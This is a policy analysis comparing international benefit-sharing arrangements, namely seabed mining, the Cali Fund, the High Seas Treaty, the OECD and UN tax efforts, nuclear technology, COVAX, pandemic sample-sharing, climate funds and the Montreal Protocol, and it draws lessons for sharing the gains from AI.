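| Control | No guaranteed seat for the United States on the governing Council | A guaranteed seat for the largest economy, and blocking power for groups of states with similar interests |

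The change kept the common heritage principle and the reserved sites but removed most of the compulsory sharing. It led most of the countries that had held back to join, with Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain all doing so within three years.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement the day after the Assembly adopted it (United Nations Treaty Series, 1994) and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998. It never became a full member because the Senate has not voted on the treaty.

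American opponents argue that the concessions were too small. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* accepts that the agreement removed compulsory technology transfer, but objects that governments must still help the Enterprise and developing countries get equipment they can't buy commercially. It calls for the United States to withdraw its signature. Critics also dislike a rule that the 1994 agreement left unchanged. A country that produces oil or gas from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must pay the Authority 1% of the value from the sixth year, rising to 7%, to share among its members. No country appears to have paid anything yet.

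These are real objections, but opponents could respond to each concession by asking for another. The industrial countries that joined in the 1990s accepted the same terms, so the terms alone don't explain why the United States stayed out. A minority of senators could block the treaty, and the country already had most of its benefits without joining.

### Mining without the Authority

Seabed mining has so far produced no money to share. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), the Authority has 171 member states and the European Union, but it has not authorised any mining, and the Enterprise is still in development. The mining rules, including the method for dividing the proceeds, are unfinished, and talks will continue into 2027.

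The United States' absence is only part of the reason. Mining four kilometres under water is expensive, and many governments now worry about the damage it could do. More than 40 of them, including Brazil, Mexico and Britain, support a moratorium, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

Even a successful mine would pay each country very little. Suppose it sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 6% royalty. The Authority would collect $120 million a year, or about $700,000 for each member state if the money were split equally.

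Since 2025 the United States has been preparing to license seabed mining on its own. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) requires a licence to explore and a permit to mine, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *US moves to reduce deep sea mining permit times* (2026). A NOAA rule of January 2026 lets a company apply for both at once.

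In May NOAA certified one of the company's exploration applications, a step required before it can issue a licence. The application covers about 122,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, nearly the area of Greece, according to *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. Two conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld material the public was entitled to see. On 9 November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December on its application to explore and mine.

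The 1980 act originally had its own sharing rule, which taxed seabed metals at 0.75% of their value and set the money aside for a future treaty. The tax lapsed in 1990, before anyone had mined anything. A company that mines under the act today would owe the Authority nothing.

The Metals Company also holds exploration contracts from the Authority through two subsidiaries, NORI, which Nauru sponsors, and TOML, which Tonga sponsors. Both subsidiaries have sued the Authority, in the first case between opposing parties that the Seabed Disputes Chamber has heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reported that the Authority nonetheless extended NORI's contract in July 2026. If the Authority keeps working with a group that is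 asking a non-member for permission to mine, other companies may conclude that they risk little by asking too.

The United States has some legal duties even outside the treaty. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law also requires non-members to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage, and that these duties can be separated from the bargain over who gets the minerals. If so, a state that stays out mainly avoids the duty to share. Member states have some leverage because they have promised not to recognise claims to minerals taken outside the system. For example, The Metals Company has planned to process nodules in Japan, a member state, which would have to decide whether to allow it.

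As with AI, a few countries had the technology to mine the seabed, and poorer ones claimed a right to share in the gains. But no country owns the deep seabed, so a miner has some reason to want a licence that most of the world recognises. AI companies work on their own governments' territory and need no such licence. The seabed negotiations also concerned profits that nobody had yet made. AI already earns large sums, so governments are less likely to spend 30 years arguing over hypothetical profits.

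### One per cent for genetic data

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gives countries a claim to a share of what others earn from their plants, animals and microbes. Cheap gene sequencing has made this claim much easier to avoid. A company that wants to use a Brazilian microbe may no longer need a sample from Brazil, because it can download the genetic sequence from a free public database.

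In 2024 the convention's members created the Cali Fund to close the gap, and it opened in February 2025. The members ask for 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue from sizeable companies in industries that rely on genetic sequences, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The payment doesn't depend on which sequences a company used, because tracing them would be nearly impossible.

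A drug company with revenue of $60 billion and profit of $15 billion would owe $60 million under the revenue measure and $150 million under the profit measure, so it would presumably choose the revenue measure. The fund's designers mentioned a possible total of $1 billion a year.

By October 2026 the fund had received $7,085, or about $36 for each of the convention's 196 members. The British firm Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian firm E-BIOM $1,085, and the British firm TierraViva AI $1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571.

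The payments are voluntary, and no country has passed a law to encourage them. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Free riding is a worse problem here than in a fund with many government donors, because a company that pays alone helps its rivals at its own shareholders' expense. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they fear paying twice if a country with its own access rules doesn't accept the fund's certificates.

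The drug industry blames the fund's design. Its international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026) found in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* that the federation had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The industry may have a point, since a company that earns 5% of its revenue from products based on genetic sequences pays as much as one that earns all of it that way. But charging only for those products would cut the first company's bill by 95% and give every company a reason to deny that its products are based on genetic sequences.

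Governments discussed this at the convention's summit in Armenia in October 2026. In a letter included in the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the summit's president asked ministers whether companies should be able to base their payments only on the relevant products, and whether the fund should start operating fully or wait for better rules. The president's draft decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the rates "indicative" and proposed a working group, subject to funding, to develop the system further.

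The United States is the only UN member that has never joined the convention. American companies could still pay into the fund, and the US government runs GenBank, one of the world's main genetic sequence databases. But the fact that the United States hasn't joined can't explain why so few European and Japanese companies have paid, since their governments all agreed to the fund.

An older treaty on crop seeds suggests that a legal duty to pay helps only a little. Its standard contract requires breeders who take seeds from the shared collections to pay 0.77% of their sales of any resulting variety that others can't freely use for research. The treaty took effect in 2004, but the first such payment, about $119,000, came in 2018. Breeding a variety takes years, and many breeders avoided the contract by getting seeds elsewhere.

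Of the three cases, genetic data is the closest to AI in how companies make their money. AI developers also draw on material from all over the world, and a flat percentage avoids the question of how much any one text or picture added to a product's value, which nobody can answer. OpenAI and Anthropic together would owe about $105 million a year at the Cali Fund's revenue rate, but nothing in the fund's record suggests that they would pay if the request were voluntary. The UN has suggested that technology platforms might donate a small percentage of their transactions to the Global Fund for AI, but that idea has the same weakness.

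### A treaty that started without the United States

Part of the High Seas Treaty of 2023 also deals with genetic resources, in this case from marine life in the two-thirds of the ocean outside national waters. A company might find an enzyme or a drug there in a deep-sea sponge. Members must share samples and data. Rich members also pay into a fund each year, at first an amount equal to half their dues to the treaty's budget. The members may later switch to payments linked to sales of products made from these resources.

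The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect. It reached 60 in September 2025, took effect on 17 January 2026, and had 100 members by September 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). China is a member, but the United States, which signed in 2023, has not ratified.

Countries have a reason to join the treaty quickly, because only members may vote on its rules. Members will decide how the treaty's institutions work at their first conference, in New York in January 2027. Walters (2026) reported in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* that South Africa, a large maritime state, will probably miss the chance to vote there. Germany, Canada and Australia all ratified the treaty in the same week in September.

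This shows that a treaty with a sharing rule can start without the United States, but the amounts shared are very small. If rich members owed $10 million a year in dues, they would add $5 million to the fund. Much of the treaty's appeal comes from its marine reserves and environmental assessments. An AI agreement could likewise attract countries that value a vote on common standards, but the treaty's members haven't yet shown that they will pay large sums.

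### Taxing profits where the customers are

Tax deals involve far more money than the Cali Fund or seabed mining, and they also involve many of the companies that lead in AI. Under rules that date from the 1920s, a country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Google can therefore earn a lot from advertising in a country where it has no office, and that country may collect little or no tax on the profit.

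In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories, including the United States, agreed on a tax plan they had negotiated at the OECD. Its first part would have moved the right to tax some company profits to the countries where customers live. It would have applied to companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, and customers' countries would have shared the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

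For example, a company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $30 billion has $20 billion of profit above the 10% margin. Other countries could tax $5 billion of that, divided among them according to sales. A country with 2% of the sales could tax $100 million, raising $25 million at a tax rate of 25%. The OECD estimated that governments would gain $17 billion to $32 billion a year in total, at least five times the Global Fund for AI's target.

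The rule would have let other countries tax a substantial part of AI profits. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would have annual revenue of about $463 billion and profit of about $261 billion. The formula would let other countries tax roughly $54 billion of that profit, before adjustments. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing until they made a profit.

The negotiators gave the United States a veto over this part. The treaty needed ratification by at least 30 countries that together held 600 of 999 points, based on where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 points, which left 513 for all the other countries, so the treaty could not take effect even if they all ratified it. The rule made sense because moving the taxing rights over American profits would mean little if the United States refused to give them up.

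The second part, a minimum tax of 15% on large companies in every country where they operate, was much harder for one government to block. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a tax haven and pays $50 million (5%) in tax there, $100 million less than the minimum. The haven can collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. A home country that stayed out would give up the revenue, and other countries could still tax its companies.

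### The exemption for American companies

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He also told officials to prepare retaliation against countries whose taxes fell unfairly on American companies. The House then passed its tax on investors from such countries.

The threat succeeded. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the parts of the minimum tax that countries collect on profits earned outside their borders, and Congress dropped the investor tax. More than 140 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies must still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The United States argued, with some justification, that it already had its own minimum taxes on its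 companies' foreign profits.

The minimum tax has survived this. European Union members, Britain, Japan and South Korea, among others, still apply it to companies based there. But those companies now have a complaint about their American competitors, and they may press it harder each year. Most of the proceeds also go to richer countries and former tax havens, so the tax would have done little for the poorest countries even if it had fully succeeded. The plan to move taxing rights, which offered more to the countries where customers live, has raised nothing.

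### Retaliation against digital taxes

Some countries taxed large technology companies without waiting for the OECD. In 2019, France introduced a digital services tax of 3% on these companies' revenue from French users. Britain followed in 2020 with a 2% tax, which now raises roughly £800 million a year. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

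Countries can collect these taxes without the consent of the companies' home country. The United States can only retaliate against countries that impose them. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, which Canada expected to raise about C$7 billion over five years. Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, dropped the tax two days later, one day before the first payments were due.

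On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, regardless of any trade deals it has signed. Roughly half of the OECD's European members have proposed, announced or adopted such a tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. A month later he announced a trade investigation into the European Union's fines on American technology companies, so the pressure extends beyond taxes to regulation.

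Trump may not be able to impose tariffs as fast as he threatened. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law, and other trade laws usually require an investigation first. But a government that collects a few hundred million dollars from a digital tax may not want to risk tens of billions of dollars in exports by counting on a delay. A country that sells little to the United States has less to fear, though it may still want American aid, weapons or chips.

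There are reasons to object to these taxes besides American self-interest. They fall on revenue, so a company owes them even when it makes a loss, and a 3% tax takes 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin. Companies may also pass the taxes on to customers. France's tax raised costs for advertisers as well as for Google. The high revenue thresholds exempt most local companies, which makes the complaint of discrimination plausible.

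An AI company without profits would owe nothing under the OECD plan but could immediately owe a tax on its revenue. Most existing digital taxes cover advertising, online marketplaces and social media, so chatbot subscriptions might not be taxed unless governments extended the rules. The United States would probably treat a tax on AI sales much as it treats the existing digital taxes.

### The UN tax talks

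Many developing countries thought the OECD plan gave them too little and rich countries had dominated the talks. Led by the African states, they moved the negotiation to the UN, where every country has one vote. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the terms for a tax convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. Britain, Japan and the United States voted against.

The United States walked out of the first session of the UN tax convention talks in February 2025 and invited others to follow. None did, and even governments that had voted against the talks stayed to influence the text. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to write a framework convention and two protocols, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). One protocol covers the taxation of cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other covers tax disputes. Eurodad's *UN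 Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators had formal drafts of all three documents by September 2026, with about a year left.

The protocol on services matters most for AI. It could give a country an agreed right to tax what its residents pay a foreign company for digital services, even if the company has no office there. An agreed rule would also make it harder for the United States to single out one country for retaliation, because dozens would be applying the same tax.

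But existing bilateral tax treaties may still forbid it. Some states therefore want the new convention to require members to renegotiate those treaties to fit it, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. If the United States stayed out, it would not be bound by that requirement, so a country with a US tax treaty might have to choose between keeping the treaty and taxing American companies' services.

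In one respect, a right to tax is worth more to a poor country than a promise of aid, because the country collects the money itself and doesn't depend on a donor's next budget. SAIIA's *Positioning the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) argues that fairer taxing rights could reduce the need for costly debt and external finance. But the amount a country collects depends on how much its people buy, so India would gain a lot and Malawi very little.

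### What weaker terms achieved

The table compares the agreements by what their supporters conceded, what the United States did, and how much money had moved by late 2026.

| Agreement | Main concession | The United States | Other states | Money for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Compulsory technology transfer and most payments dropped or postponed in 1994 | Signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified; now preparing its own licences | Nearly all joined | None |
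| Cali Fund | Payment left voluntary | Never joined the parent convention | Agreed to the fund but passed no laws to fill it | $7,085 |
| High Seas Treaty | Payments start small | Signed but has not ratified | 100 members | None yet, since members have still to set a budget |
| OECD transfer of taxing rights | An effective American veto | Rejected the deal | Waiting for a treaty that can't start without it | None |
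| OECD minimum tax | American groups exempt from much of it | Stays outside with its own rules | Many apply it | Real revenue, but mostly for richer countries |
| UN tax convention | Not yet settled | Left the talks | Still negotiating | None yet |

Weaker terms did not bring the United States fully into any of these agreements. The minimum tax came closest to success, because an exemption ended the dispute with the United States and the other countries kept most of their own system. The 1994 seabed agreement did bring in almost every other industrial country. This mattered because those countries pay most of the Authority's costs. If the only aim had been to bring in the United States, the concessions would not have been worth making.

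The seabed negotiators also made their concessions before the United States had ratified, and could not take them back when it didn't. Making concessions depend on the leading country's ratification can fail too. The OECD negotiators in effect did this for the transfer of taxing rights, and one country's refusal blocked the transfer for everyone. The High Seas Treaty avoided both problems by setting a ratification threshold that other countries could reach without the leading one, though it required so little money that few governments had reason to object.

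The other states mostly stayed together. No large group of countries followed the United States out of the UN tax talks, and the Seabed Authority has kept its members while the United States prepares to bypass it. Raising money has been much harder. Among these arrangements, only taxes that each government collects under its own law have brought in significant sums, and Canada's retreat suggests that a government acting alone may not be able to keep even those taxes.

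## Earlier agreements to share technology and money: nuclear power, vaccines, climate and the ozone layer

The agreements on the seabed, genetic data and company taxes have brought poorer countries very little. Under some other agreements, governments did share technology or money across borders: nuclear know-how from the 1950s onward, vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and money for climate projects and for protecting the ozone layer. They kept some of their promises for decades and dropped others within a few years.

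### The plan to own nuclear technology together

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the UN, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a nuclear bomb, starting with uranium mining. The authority would license harmless uses of nuclear technology, such as medical research, and could inspect any country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The United States, which then had about nine bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

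The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before inspections began, and it refused to give up its veto. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project and open its territory while the United States was still armed, while the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing. On 30 December 1946 a UN commission backed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

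A single international laboratory for advanced AI, such as MAGIC, would raise the same question of who stops first. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, though relations between Washington and Moscow were worsening in 1946 for many other reasons, and the plan may have had little chance in any form.

### Nuclear technology in exchange for inspections

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would pass it on to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but it never handled much uranium because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with recipients. The United States exported roughly 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mostly for research reactors. That was enough in principle for hundreds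 of bombs, and American officials later spent decades trying to get it back.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general rule. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they got a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

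The amount of technology shared under this bargain is modest. The IAEA's main fund for technical cooperation has recently had a little under €100 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, or roughly €650,000 each. It pays for work such as training radiotherapists, breeding hardier crops and controlling insect pests, and some of this has done a lot of good. In Senegal, the agency helped to nearly wipe out the tsetse fly in a farming region near Dakar by releasing sterilised males. But only about 30 countries have nuclear power, and Africa's only nuclear power station is in South Africa. Most of the 30 either developed the technology themselves or bought reactors on commercial terms, often with loans from the seller's government.

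Members pay for inspections mainly through assessed contributions, while the technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary ones. Developing countries have complained about this for years, with good reason, since it gives a more secure budget to inspections, the half of the bargain that matters most to the nuclear powers.

The treaty has nonetheless lasted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Technical help probably explains only a small part of this. A country that gives up the bomb gains a good deal if its neighbours do the same, as Argentina and Brazil found when they ended their rival programmes. West Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American military protection, which they could have lost by building a bomb.

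Countries that stayed outside were sometimes penalized too, but a country with a large enough market can apparently get the benefits of membership without joining. In 1992 the main exporting countries agreed to sell nuclear equipment only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In 2008 the United States urged them to exempt India, and they did, although India had made its first nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use.

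Political scientists disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology made the world more dangerous. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power have rarely built bombs, partly because they attract attention and have more to lose from sanctions. For AI, the disagreement matters most to proposals that give away powerful models, because the giver could not later cut off access, as a nuclear exporter can by stopping the supply of reactor fuel.

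### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

COVAX was a joint scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. The vaccine alliance Gavi, the WHO and an epidemic research fund called CEPI set it up in 2020. Richer countries could buy doses through it, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. It aimed to distribute about two billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX's first shipment, 600,000 doses for Ghana, arrived on 24 February 2021, according to Global Issues' *UN-backed COVAX mechanism delivers its 1 billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose* (2022). COVAX then fell behind. In the table below, the figures for March 2021 come from *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, those for Africa from *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*, and the total for the year from *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. The figures for poorer members come from an evaluation by 3ie, a research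 organisation that studies development programmes.

| Period | Doses planned or expected | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of March 2021 | Up to 100 million | 38 million |
| First half of 2021, African countries only | 66 million | 18.2 million |
| To the end of 2021, all members | About 2 billion | 957 million |
| To the end of 2021, the poorer members only | 950 million | 833 million |

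COVAX therefore came fairly close to its target for the poorer members but missed the overall target by half. It had delivered only 240 million doses by 8 September 2021 (Gavi, 2021), so about three-quarters of the year's doses arrived in the last four months.

People in richer countries got their vaccines much sooner. Of the first 700 million doses used worldwide, 87% went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to low-income ones. By December 2021, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*, the world had used 9.72 billion doses. The two richer groups had received 6.25 billion of them and low-income countries 73 million, or about 1.7 doses per person in the richer groups and 0.1 in low-income countries.

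Without COVAX, the poorest countries would probably have had almost no COVID-19 vaccines. 3ie found that COVAX provided 79% of low-income countries' vaccine supply in 2021, and 38% of the supply in lower-middle-income countries other than India.

### Why national orders came first

Rich countries had ordered vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements, including nine each by the United States and Britain, eight by Canada and seven by the European Union. High-income countries reserved 83% of Pfizer-BioNTech's doses and 73% of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses, and had delivered little more than a million by mid-May 2021.

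COVAX couldn't order vaccines as early as other buyers because it had to sign up members and raise money first. By the end of 2020 it had raised a little over $2 billion for the poorer countries. By September 2021 it had raised more than $10 billion, but other buyers had already taken most of the early vaccine output. An extra billion dollars in the summer of 2020 would probably have bought more protection than several billion a year later.

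Export limits then reduced the supply of doses COVAX had bought. Its main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when a wave of infections was overwhelming its hospitals. Gavi's *COVAX*, which explains the supply forecast, lists uncertainty over Indian exports among three reasons for cutting the 2021 forecast by 25%. Another was that factories making the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines had trouble increasing production, which no treaty could have prevented. Gavi ran COVAX and had an interest in blaming others, but outside researchers also treat the rich countries' separate deals as the most important cause of COVAX's shortage.

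President Trump refused to join COVAX in September 2020, but Congress voted $4 billion for Gavi that December, and under President Biden the United States became the largest donor. But it had also put its own vaccine orders first, which helped cause the shortage its money was meant to relieve. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date.

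A government in an emergency will serve its own people first, as its voters would expect. According to an evaluation that Gavi published, vaccine nationalism will influence future pandemics too. Something similar could happen in an AI shortage. If a frontier AI state suddenly needed most of its computing power for defence or to keep its own economy running, a poorer country's claim to a share would be worth little unless that country already had the machines.

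### Pathogen samples for a share of the vaccines

WHO members tried to fix this in the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025. The committee vote the day before was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. In the agreement's central exchange, vaccine makers get samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and give the WHO a share of their products.

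In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the WHO's network, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with a framework for pandemic influenza. Under it, manufacturers that use the network together pay the WHO about $28 million a year and promise a share of future vaccines. The sum is small, but the companies pay it every year because they need the samples and have to pay for access to them.

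The new system would cover other pathogens with pandemic potential. Under article 12 of the text that the WHO put to its members, a participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to offer the WHO 20% of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it made them in a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

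If manufacturers had handed over 20% of the first 700 million Covid-19 vaccine doses used, the WHO would have had 140 million to distribute by about April 2021, nearly four times what COVAX had delivered by then. At least the donated half would also have arrived without anyone having to raise money or compete for a place in the queue.

Export bans are again the weak point, because a contract binds the manufacturer but its government could still stop the shipment. Under the agreement, members only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. A government with frightened voters could easily describe an export ban in those terms.

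### Where the pandemic talks stand

WHO members postponed the detailed rules for the exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign the pandemic agreement until the members adopt it. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced a text. After the latest round, which ended on 13 November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits. Negotiators plan to meet in January, February and March, and want to finish by the WHO's annual assembly in May 2027.

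They disagree mainly about how much the samples are worth. African governments want access and benefits to be on an equal footing, and have proposed what they call a federated model. Countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract to share benefits before using them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union worries that strict terms would discourage research and keep companies away, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. Namibia's delegate replied that if access is a duty and benefits are optional, "we will have written inequity into international laws".

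Both sides have a point. A company that can download a sequence from a public database has little reason to give up 20% of its output in return. But if countries held back samples to force companies to sign, vaccines would take longer to develop, and poorer countries would probably suffer most from the delay.

Pathogen samples give countries less bargaining power when the United States is absent. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and it and Argentina are the only countries to have opted out of the annex talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Former DOGE Official Driving US Bilateral Health Agreements With African Countries*. It has instead been securing promises of samples from individual countries, in deals linked to health aid. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* reported that an early draft required countries, for 25 years, to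 send samples and sequences within five days of detecting a pathogen, while the aid would run only from 2026 to 2030.

At least 11 African countries have signed such sample agreements, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). Public Citizen, an American campaign group that supports the African proposal, examined seven of the agreements. The standard text promises each country priority in receiving the resulting products, but only after the United States has met its own needs, and at the price the United States pays. The promise covers only products based "primarily" on that country's samples, so it may seldom apply, since vaccines often combine material from several places.

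The United States may also pass the samples to companies of its choice, which would have no duty to share anything with the WHO. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda won the right to know who receives the samples. Kenya and Tanzania signed health aid deals but say they refused to sign sample agreements, so some governments have room to bargain.

A health minister would understandably sign, because the aid keeps HIV clinics open now, while a share of some future vaccine depends on an annex that negotiators have been unable to finish. Governments that want a common system for AI may accept separate offers of cheap computing for the same reason.

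### What American presidents paid for climate

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. It started collecting pledges in 2014, and contributions are voluntary. The United States has paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it has promised.

| President | Pledged | Paid | Still unpaid at the end of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $3 billion, in 2014 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
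| Trump, first term | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Biden | A further $3 billion, in 2023 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Trump, second term so far | Cancelled the unpaid $4 billion | Nothing | Term not over |

Obama made his last payment, of $500 million, three days before he left office. Both he and Biden took the money from a general foreign policy account because Congress had not approved any specifically for the fund. They could therefore pay without winning a vote in Congress, but their successor could also stop paying without repealing a law. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from the fund and gave up its seat on the board.

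The fund's other donors coped better with the American exit than the WHO's members did. Governments pledged about $10.3 billion in 2014, including $3 billion from the United States. In 2019 they raised nearly $10 billion without the United States, because Britain, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden roughly doubled their pledges. Australia refused to give any more and returned only in 2023, with a small sum. Pledges in the 2023 round reached about $12.8 billion, or about $10 billion without the cancelled American money. Each round has therefore raised roughly the same amount for a decade, while prices and the need for the fund have grown. By late 2025 the fund had approved more than $18 billion for projects.

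The Green Climate Fund is now asking for pledges for the four years from 2028. The Solomon Islands, a small country that is itself eligible for the fund's help, made the first pledge at the UN climate summit in Türkiye in November 2026 (Green Climate Fund, 2026). But how much the fund raises depends on European governments and Japan, and all the largest donors among them cut their aid budgets in 2025.

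Other voluntary climate funds have similar trouble. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for things like flood defences, missed its $300 million annual target every year from 2023 to 2025, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026). It also receives 2% of the proceeds from one kind of carbon trading. This share has raised $222 million, compared with $1.9 billion in pledges. Legislatures don't have to approve it each year, but the income isn't necessarily steady because it depends on the price of carbon credits, which collapsed in the early 2010s.

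A donor to the Green Climate Fund gets little identifiable benefit in return, because slower warming benefits every country, whoever pays. Money for adaptation mostly helps the people who receive it. There is a strong moral argument for paying, since rich countries caused much of the warming, but it hasn't kept American policy consistent from one president to the next.

### How the ozone agreement paid for itself

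The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut production and use of CFCs, and later to stop almost completely.

The protocol was a very good bargain for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. American cuts would have been worth more than $1 trillion to Americans even if no other country had acted. Estimates that run so far into the future are very uncertain, but even if the agency overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still exceed the costs.

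China and India could have undone the gains by building their own CFC factories. They had done little to cause the damage and refused to join without help. Members agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund pays for the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory in India had to replace its equipment to use a different coolant, the fund would pay for the conversion but not for a bigger factory. This kept the bill small and gave donors a fairly clear idea of what their money was paying for.

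Each donor's contribution is set by a scale based on the UN's, and donors have paid well over 90% of what they owed. A committee of seven donor countries and seven recipient countries decides how to spend the money. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. This probably reassured both groups, but it can't be the main reason the donors paid. The Green Climate Fund's board is also split equally, with 12 seats each for developed and developing countries.

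Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade. From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. South Korea, which exported both cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. The threat was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the agreement and sold their products back to members.

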